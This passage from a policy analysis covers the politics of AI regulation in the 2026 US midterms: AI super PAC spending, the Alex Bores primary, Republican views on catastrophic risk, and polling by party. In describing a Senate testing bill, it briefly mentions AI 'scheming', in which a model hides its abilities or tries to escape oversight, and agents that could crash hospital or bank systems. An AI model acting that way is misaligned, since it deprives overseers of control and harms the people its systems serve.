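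Mamo's account of his conversations is more ambiguous. He said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", but were not angry about any single thing AI was doing. With some justification, a safety campaigner might take this as support for a slowdown, and a union organizer as support for job protection. Voters who feel this way probably haven't separated the two, and could follow whichever politician offers them a plausible way to regain some control.

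Voters seem least interested in catastrophic risk when they have to choose a single issue. Only 1% of respondents in Cygnal's poll chose AI, so at most 1% could have chosen it because of catastrophic risk. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Both results make sense if people think the government should deal with AI but don't choose candidates on that basis.

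That also weakens the claim that catastrophic risk is a poor subject for politics because few voters prioritize it. Few voters would have named pandemic preparedness as their top issue in 2018 or bank regulation in 2006, and governments that neglected them served their citizens badly. Candidates can use polls to decide what to talk about, but respondents have no special knowledge of how dangerous a frontier model is, and lower electricity bills would not make one safer. Persily took voters' complaints about data centers seriously, but still thought that existing liability law would be inadequate for the existential risk from AI. He suggested testing before deployment and incident reports as additional safeguards.

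Politicians have a good deal of freedom on AI because the issue has low salience. They can ignore the 64% who think AI is moving too fast, because few of those people will vote against them over it. They can also pass safety laws without waiting for public pressure, as California did in 2025, when *Reason* said data centers were still "a practical non-issue".

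## Can campaign money keep AI regulation off the agenda?

Few people choose a candidate based on AI policy, so a legislator who drops a safety bill will probably lose few votes, while one who champions it may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. If legislators reason this way, donors could keep AI regulation off the agenda without changing any voter's mind about it. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle. Two opposing networks spent about four-fifths of it.

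### Two networks with an arm for each party

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Each has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, so that it can work with whichever party wins. Late in the campaign, Leading the Future added a committee called Building the Future to help candidates who favor data centers.

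| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | A national framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Largest donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Public First Action, a nonprofit backed by Anthropic; Anthropic employees |
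| Spending for or against federal candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |

The totals come from two trackers of Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. One is Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page by the technology writer Molly White. Transformer, a publication about AI politics, runs the other, which includes the pages *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

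Both networks depend on very few donors. By the end of March, Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million, and the four donors in the table had given all but about $500,000 of it, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), an FEC filing for April through June, lists $3.41 million in receipts. Six Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million of that, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

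Much of Public First's money is harder to trace. About three-quarters of what Jobs and Democracy had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The company barred the use of its money for elections, but a large gift for other work lets a nonprofit spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

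Leading the Future has its own nonprofit with undisclosed donors, and its filings show little about where the money went. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that this hides which consultants and advertisers the network pays. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC lacks the quorum to act on the complaint, according to a summary of the investigation in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

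Political groups often announce larger sums than their filings show, and an announcement can frighten legislators even if the group never spends the money. Leading the Future said in the spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. White's tracker shows about $81 million in the super PACs. State committees and the nonprofit may account for the rest. Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group that David Sacks endorsed, promised to spend $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group.

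Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake built up a large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties, and spent heavily against a few who wanted tighter rules. In 2024 it spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, whose defeat was meant to warn other senators.

This kind of deterrence can be cheap. If an $8 million campaign against one state legislator led 20 others to abandon their AI bills, it would cost $400,000 per bill. But those 20 would have to believe that their colleague lost over AI regulation and that the same could happen to them.

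### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores as its example. He entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any in the country. It is so Democratic that the winner of the primary was almost certain to go to Congress.

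Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. It warned in an early ad that laws like New York's RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story. Bores was the only candidate the network spent significant money to defeat. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it, but kept opposing Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

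His supporters spent more than twice as much as Think Big. Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million. You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and a newer group called Guardrails Alliance spent $285,000. Together with Think Big, these groups spent nearly $27 million on one House primary.

On June 23, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

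The result doesn't show whether voters reward or punish support for AI regulation, because both front-runners supported it. It is also unclear whether Think Big's money defeated Bores. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, his onetime boss, contributed $10 million to help him. But Bores lost by only a few thousand votes, so $8 million in attacks could have made the difference.

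The attacks may also have helped Bores. He was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin credits the backlash for Bores's rise. But Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, which gives Calvin a reason to favor this explanation, and $18 million in supportive spending would raise most candidates' poll numbers. NPR's reporters also concluded that the spending had mainly raised Bores's profile, but they were counting money spent both for and against him.

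Leading the Future got a poor return on its $8.2 million. The network kept a leading advocate of AI regulation out of Congress, but the nomination went to a co-sponsor of the same law. Public First also did badly. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said Public First had wanted to be able to claim that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

Both men had their names on the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future attacked only the one who had led the effort to pass it. A cautious legislator could still conclude that it is safe to co-sponsor an AI bill but dangerous to write one. That would be a success for the network, because a bill needs a legislator willing to write it and spend months negotiating it.

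Public First's spending weakens the industry's threat to spend against legislators who propose AI regulation. Fairshake had no rival of comparable size in 2024, so a crypto critic it targeted had little outside help. After June, a legislator considering an AI safety bill could see that the industry might spend $8 million against them, and that other donors might spend more than twice that in their defense.

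### South Carolina and the general election

After the primaries, the networks spent much more cautiously. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election and Leading the Future $7.4 million. About 31% of Leading the Future's general election spending was in competitive races, nearly all of it for one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

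The share rose in the final week. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, and Stan puts its support for Graham at $4.8 million. Roughly half of the money therefore went to Graham's race, unless some of the $4.8 million paid for her primary. The network's money is often described as going mostly to safe seats, which is true of the number of races but not necessarily of the dollars. Even White's later figure of $5.2 million for Graham is only about 8% of what the two networks spent over the whole cycle.

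The data center industry had just begun to spend on elections, and its first goal was to elect Darline Graham to the Senate in South Carolina, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose ads called Graham "Data Center Darline." Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1998.

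Graham had problems besides AI money that may explain her defeat. She was a political newcomer who got the seat after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in July and Trump lobbied the governor to appoint her. Many South Carolina Republicans resented this as nepotism, and some organized a write-in campaign for Ralph Norman, the congressman she had narrowly beaten in a runoff. *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) reports that she ran about 10 points behind the Republican candidate for governor.

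Most of that gap seems to have existed before the industry's late spending. Around October 10, days before Building the Future started advertising in the middle of the month, a county party chairman who had criticized Graham predicted that she would win by two to four points and the candidate for governor by 10 to 12. Both predictions were too optimistic, but they implied a gap of 6 to 10 points. The network probably spent so much on Graham because she was at risk of losing. Its money may have made Andrews's nickname for her more believable, though no available evidence separates that effect from the others.

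Elsewhere, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", leaving out the losses of Republicans it had supported. Its Democratic arm spent almost $600,000 in Colorado against Representative Gabe Evans, who lost. Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that year, so these results are weak evidence of the money's effect.

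Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tries to measure the effect of candidates' positions instead. The magazine scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters". The article doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if their positions on AI had no effect.

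### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs often advertise how many of their candidates won, but they can raise that number by backing people who would have won anyway. American Mission stayed out of the first round of the Republican primary for an open House seat in Lubbock, Texas. After businessman Tom Sell finished with 40% of the vote, more than double anyone else's share, the group spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff, The Texas Tribune reported.

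A super PAC's win rate can be far from its effect on elections. In a hypothetical case, one super PAC gives $200,000 each to nine candidates who have a 95% chance of winning, and $4 million to a tenth who has a 40% chance. Another backs ten underdogs, each with a 30% chance. On average, the first would back about nine winners and the second three, even if neither's spending changed a single result.

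| | Super PAC that backs favorites | Super PAC that backs underdogs |
|---|---|---|
| Wins to expect without its money | 8.95 (nine times 0.95, plus 0.4) | 3 (ten times 0.3) |
| Actual wins | 9 | 5 |
| Win rate | 90% | 50% |
| Wins above expectation | 0.05 | 2 |

The first group has a 90% win rate, although it changed almost nothing. If its one loser was the expensive tenth candidate, 69% of its money went to a losing campaign. The second group has a lower win rate but may have gained two seats. That gain is uncertain, because ten such underdogs would win five or more races about 15% of the time by luck alone.

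White's *Election results* covers super PAC money from the AI and crypto industries in the primaries for 88 seats. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%. Yet 28% of the dollars went to the losing side, because the largest sums tend to go to the races that are hardest to win.

Money probably has its greatest effect in open primaries for safe seats, where voters can't rely on party labels and know little about the candidates. Chris Gober, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, won a Republican nomination in Texas after American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. The spending may have helped him win, but Gober also had his own connections and message, so it is unclear whether he would have won without it.

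### What the advertisements were about

The ad for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" who would help Texas "defeat China" by investing in technology. It did not explicitly mention AI. In an ad for another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, American Mission praised her support for "American innovation", the police and a lower cost of living.

These ads were typical of both sides. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital ads "largely avoided" AI. By August the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, had collected more than 175 ads by AI super PACs for federal and state candidates, and most did not discuss AI as an issue. The attack on Bores was an exception, at least at first.

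Avoiding the subject made sense for Leading the Future because its cause was unpopular. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, paid for that poll, and people readily disapprove of a donor when a pollster mentions one. Public First had less to fear from public opinion, so its silence suggests that its strategists also doubted AI safety would win many votes.

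An ad about crime or China can still help a donor who cares only about AI. The ad gives voters a reason to choose the candidate, and the candidate will know who paid for it. But it builds no public support for the donor's AI policy, and the winner can't say that voters chose her because of that policy.

Democrats and their allies made data centers a campaign issue. They spent $140 million on advertising against them, Newsweek reported, about 14 times what Leading the Future spent on the whole general election. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and named the county where one of the world's largest data centers was being built. Fairshake had helped to remove Brown from the Senate two years earlier, and he won a seat back with a campaign that attacked another part of the technology industry.

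Most of the $140 million went toward messages about electricity, water and tax breaks, so it did little to make the case for rules on frontier models. A few groups advertised about AI itself. Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California over their positions on AI, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together criticized Republicans' AI records in four states.

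### State legislatures

State races may offer donors more influence for less money. A state legislative campaign is usually far cheaper than one for Congress, local news coverage is thin, and states have passed all the binding American laws on catastrophic risk so far. By June, more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to the Tech Oversight Project. Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million over the cycle, and Meta and Google jointly set up a $10 million super PAC for California's legislative races.

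Leading the Future says AI policy should be set in Washington, but it endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures. In Florida it pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor. Public First also ran ads for him, praising his apparent opposition to preemption. Donalds has since proposed federal rules for data centers and signaled support for Governor DeSantis's AI bill of rights, so the pledge doesn't seem to have made him an opponent of regulation.

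In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop his AI transparency bill. He campaigned for the state Senate against "tech oligarch" money, won in June, and promised to keep working on AI. Republicans in conservative Utah are used to seeing politicians obey the president, so Fiefia's victory is a more useful test of whether a candidate can defy him and win than Bores's defeat in Manhattan. But it is only one race, and voters may have liked Fiefia for other reasons.

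### What the money bought

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Judged by the best-known races, he was right. Leading the Future didn't keep supporters of regulation out of Manhattan's seat, and it lost the general election race it spent the most on. No preemption law passed. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. Public First also lost the race it spent the most on.

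Some campaign finance experts would look for the money's effects in Congress rather than in election results. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily and "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, instead thinks the super PACs mainly help "kindred spirits" who already share their views. He also noted that new members have little say over what Congress passes.

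The candidates Public First supported fit both accounts. Its Republican arm spent nearly $1 million to support Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, and in November she and two other House members published an outline for AI safety legislation. Its Democratic arm spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission. The network may have gained influence over both women, or it may have picked them because they were already interested in the subject. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the two women's records before and after the spending with those of similar members the network didn't support.

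Companies can also buy access more directly, through lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, before most of the campaign ads had aired. A meeting about the wording of an audit clause may help them more than having a sympathetic first-term member in Congress.

Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It did so for journalists, who covered his Manhattan House primary as a national battle over AI. The effect on voters was probably small, since most of the networks' other ads didn't mention AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked only 29th of 39. Data centers, and later the attack on Hugging Face, gave people far more reason to think about AI than the primary did.

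If the campaign against Bores was meant to frighten other legislators, it had little visible effect in the following weeks. Thirteen days after the primary, Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which the legislature had already passed, and the FRONTIER Act followed in late July. Its sponsors risked less than Bores had, because the bill includes the national standard that Leading the Future wants. Trahan's plan to strengthen the bill after the midterms is better evidence that she, at least, isn't afraid of the network.

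Bills that nobody dared to write would leave no such record. Many state legislatures meet in January 2027 for the first time since the primary. If fewer members than before are lead sponsors of frontier AI bills, especially members who expect a difficult primary, Leading the Future's $8.2 million may have had more effect than is apparent from the election results.

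## Will AI risk divide voters and politicians by party?

Leading the Future and Public First each run one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, which works only while both parties are open to persuasion. Rules on frontier models could become a partisan cause, as climate policy did, if Republicans followed Trump in calling AI takeover a hoax and Democrats took the opposite view. But many Republicans wanted to regulate AI before he posted this, and some told reporters afterward that he was wrong.

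### Republicans who want regulation

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri regards AI agents as products whose makers should answer for the damage they do. If a company recklessly builds an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible," he said at a hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He had just announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that hacking laws can require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human told the agent to attack.

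Hawley also has religious and economic reasons. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, he attacked transhumanism, the ambition to overcome human limits through technology, as hostile to the country's Christian heritage and to working people. He has sponsored bills to keep AI companions away from minors and to make employers report layoffs caused by AI.

His main bill on catastrophic risk is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which he wrote with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California also uses. Developers of these models would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.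 Officials would run classified tests for loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a model hides its abilities or tries to escape oversight.

Developers would have to take the test, but the bill gives officials no power to block a model over a bad result. Within 360 days, though, the secretary of energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

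The bill's definitions are broad. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would technically cover a chatbot that writes more paragraphs than a user requested. The bill also counts "a significant erosion" of healthy labor markets as an adverse incident, while California's law leaves out job losses. Hawley and Blumenthal describe superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains, a phrase Sanders and Casar used a year later. But Hawley and Blumenthal's definition also requires long periods of independent operation and the potential for the AI to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

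Texas congressman Nathaniel Moran also addresses catastrophic risk directly. He and Ted Lieu want AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has spoken of "The Terminator risk", the possibility that AI becomes something like an independent species that doesn't share human values.

**Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis are mainly concerned with harms other than catastrophic risk.** Blackburn, whose state is home to Nashville's music industry, organized her proposals for a national AI law around children, creators, conservatives and communities. DeSantis has called federal preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. He wants Florida to stay free to protect children and to control how data centers affect its power and water. Both defend powers that a state could use to pass a catastrophic-risk law, but neither has made such a law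 a main goal.

Steve Bannon belongs to both groups. He signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and he attacks the wealth and political influence of the companies building it.

Distrust of those companies doesn't always make Republicans favor regulation. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans in Congress who distrust the largest AI companies so much that they dismiss the warnings as a way to make money. Vance used the same reasoning in his "Trojan horse" remark. Hawley is similarly suspicious but concludes that Congress should make the companies pay for the harm their products cause.

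### How Republicans in Congress answered Trump

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, said the danger was "a real thing". A dozen is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, but they seldom contradict Trump on the record seven weeks before an election.

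House Speaker Mike Johnson defended President Trump by narrowing his claim, saying the hoax was only the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. On that reading, a Republican can agree with Trump and still support incident reports.

At Hawley's hearing, most of the other Republicans talked about China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears, then said "what we don't want to do is fall behind China". Ashley Moody of Florida asked witnesses about incident reporting and transparency. None of this amounts to denying the danger. Republicans who argue as Ernst did could accept a yearly audit more easily than a pause.

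### Why voters might follow their leaders

Most people have no settled opinion on what a safety audit should contain, so they may adopt one from a politician they trust. Political scientists call the politician's signal a cue. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely move toward the shared position when leaders of both parties agree, and split along party lines when the leaders disagree.

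It is hard to show that leaders cause the split, because voters may choose leaders who already agree with them. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz addressed this problem by using surveys in which the same people were interviewed several times. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest part of their Social Security taxes became a prominent issue. Lenz found that people mostly adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred, and he found little sign that they switched candidates over the issue.

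In an experiment for *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump held the liberal position on an issue and others that he held the conservative one. Both statements were true, because he had taken both positions on many issues. Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard was his. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics and among strong Republicans. Because the researchers assigned the statements at random, prior agreement with Trump can't explain the result.

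Party cues have limited influence on voters' opinions. John Bullock found in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) that when people learned even a little about a policy, the information affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did.

If the theory holds for AI, Republicans, especially Trump's admirers, should have become less worried about an AI takeover after September 14. Democrats should have become more worried, since they distrust him and their leaders were warning about the risk. Views on an easy-to-understand proposal, such as an off switch, should have changed less.

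### What the polls show

YouGov asked Americans in 2023 and again in September 2026 whether they were concerned that AI would end humanity. It divided respondents by ideology, which overlaps with party but isn't the same. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The resulting 17-point gap opened almost entirely because liberals grew more worried. Much else happened in the three years between the polls, so they can't isolate the effect of Trump's posts, but they show no collapse in conservative concern.

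Other polls of both parties' supporters asked different questions. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported an early YouGov survey of registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* covers the summer of 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives results from a University of Pennsylvania survey that asked 1,330 adults about government action, and ScienceBlog reported the answers by party. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) covered a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. Two polls came within a week of the posts. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that names no sponsor, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the other.

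| When | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | WIOD |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| February–March 2026 | The government has done too little on AI | 77% | 53% | ScienceBlog |
| June 2026 | AI should have an off switch | 88% | 83% | Cawley |
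| June 2026 | Companies should test AI before release | 72% | 72% | Cawley |
| September 15–16, 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| September 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The parties were already 24 points apart on government action in March, six months before Trump called the danger a hoax, so his remark does not fully explain the large gaps at the bottom of the table. The gaps are widest on questions about how alarmed people are and what the government has done, and narrow on questions about specific precautions.

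Many Republicans don't seem to have taken any cue from Trump in the days after the posts. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Twenty-eight percent thought he put safety first. Two weeks later, he made his position harder to follow by signing the accord on AI controls.

The share of likely voters who said the government needed to regulate AI rose from 61% in March to 64% in September, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. If Republicans make up about 35% of likely voters, a 20-point drop among them would have lowered the total by seven points. Rising support among Democrats and independents could have offset some of that, but such a large drop among Republicans looks unlikely.

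Longer trends give the theory more support. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in Pew's surveys since 2021. By June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, the two parties were equally worried. Democratic concern had risen from 46% in 2023 to 51%, as Mahoning Matters noted, while Republican concern had fallen. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties' opinions of AI companies were roughly the same in 2024 and far apart two years later.

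Republicans might have felt more comfortable with almost any technology under a president they liked. Yet despite his enthusiasm for AI, the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). This was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

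The parties may divide more over whether to risk falling behind other countries for the sake of safety than over whether AI is dangerous. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and take that risk of falling behind. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control, but they disagreed more about competing with other countries.

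### Votes and sponsors in Congress

Recorded votes offer little evidence so far of whether AI risk will divide the parties, because neither chamber of Congress appears to have voted on a catastrophic-risk bill. The Senate's 99–1 vote was about who may regulate AI. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images posted without consent, including AI fakes. Trump supported that law, so the vote doesn't show how Republicans vote on AI when he opposes a bill.

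Republicans have joined Democrats in sponsoring frontier-model bills that cover testing, audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns, but they have not sponsored a general halt. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had one sponsor from each party when they introduced it, and Lieu and Moran's has one from each. The FRONTIER Act began with three from each. No Republican joined Sanders, Casar and Ocasio-Cortez in announcing the superintelligence ban and the data center moratorium. On narrower subjects such as AI scams, a tracker by the law firm Steptoe also lists bills with sponsors from both parties.

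These lists make Congress look more united than it is. A sponsor who wants a bill to seem bipartisan needs only one partner from the other party, who may be unusual in that party. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was the leading advocate of the moratorium on state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote.

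### Climate change and genetically modified food

Climate change shows how an issue that barely divides the parties can come to divide them. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Voters in the two parties were also close that year, when 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42%, according to Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008). Both presidential nominees that year favored a cap on emissions, so voters had split by party before the nominees fully did. In 2022 every Republican in Congress voted against the Democrats' main climate law.

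Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans became skeptical of climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, who appeared often in news coverage of it. If they are right, Obama and Harris could reduce Republican support for AI regulation by campaigning for it, whatever Trump says.

Genetically modified food did not divide the parties, though it also involved a new technology, distrust of large companies and a dispute about risk. Neither party's leaders made it a test of loyalty, and in 2016 Pew found that about four in ten people in each party thought such food was worse for health. That same year, after Vermont required labels, members of both parties in Congress voted to override state labeling laws with a weaker national standard. An issue can therefore stay nonpartisan and still end up lightly regulated.

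AI resembles climate change in that one party's president has called the danger a hoax and the other party's leaders have taken it up. But the economic interests divide less neatly by party. Strict climate rules threatened coal and oil jobs in many Republican areas. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) cites Brookings Institution research showing that 62 of the 100 counties where jobs are most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. Meanwhile, developers are putting many data centers in rural areas. Both parties therefore have voters with a grievance against the industry, which should slow a clean split along party lines.

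### Which party owns the issue

If a party owned AI as an issue, voters would prefer that party on AI by a clear margin in poll after poll, regardless of the pollster or wording. Democrats have long had such a lead on health care. The lead should last through a bad month for the party, and voters should have some idea of what the party would do about AI.

Neither party had a clear lead on AI in autumn 2026. A New York Times/Siena poll released on September 15 gave Republicans a lead of 42% to 40% on handling AI, within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. They trailed by 7 points on the economy, so AI was a relative strength for an unpopular party. Days later, Rasmussen Reports found a "significant advantage" for Democrats. But AP-NORC found the parties almost level at the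 end of the month, with 39% trusting neither, and an NBC News poll in March had also been nearly even. These polls therefore don't establish that Trump's posts cost Republicans their edge.

Poll results differ partly because the polls offer different choices. When people are pressed to pick a party, each party gets about 40%, and when they can say "neither," each gets about 20%. The second kind of poll is more informative here because it shows how many people have no preference.

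Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI in AP-NORC's poll, which gave Democrats an opening they hadn't used. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argued in September that neither party was willing to exploit voters' distrust of AI companies. Rothschild's explanation is that Democrats called the issue urgent but had no common plan. Age may matter more in the long run, since Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

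### Does division help regulation pass?

A party that owns an issue has a reason to spend time on it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could wait a year for a vote, even though almost everyone in Congress could agree that AI needs some rules, because no leader expected to gain much by holding a vote or lose much by refusing. If the parties were sharply divided, Democrats could promise safety laws and blame Republicans for blocking them, and their supporters would be angry if Democrats failed to deliver. Democrats passed the 2022 climate law this way, without any Republican votes.

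They could do so because that law was mostly tax credits and spending, which the Senate can pass in a budget bill without 60 votes. Audits, incident reports and a power to suspend models mostly wouldn't qualify, so an AI safety law would still need Republican support. Solender points out that Congress passed its large infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 with votes from both parties, after a pandemic and an attack on the Capitol. A serious AI incident might also lead the parties to vote together, but probably not if Republicans had spent years calling such incidents a hoax.

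One-party policies are also easier to undo. Republicans repealed much of the climate law in 2025, the same year Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

The balance is different in the states. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all three states that have passed catastrophic-risk laws, so they didn't need Republican votes. Division might encourage more Democratic states to pass similar laws, but it would make them less likely in Texas or Florida. It could also weaken the Republican defense of states' rights that helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Division is much more likely to block a federal law before 2029 than to help it pass. Before the midterms, Lieu privately proposed that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House.

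## Does a manifesto promise become law? The British case

Britain's Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Unlike supporters of an AI safety law in the US Congress, it didn't need its opponents' votes to pass legislation. By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill to create the promised rules, and the business secretary was arguing against one.

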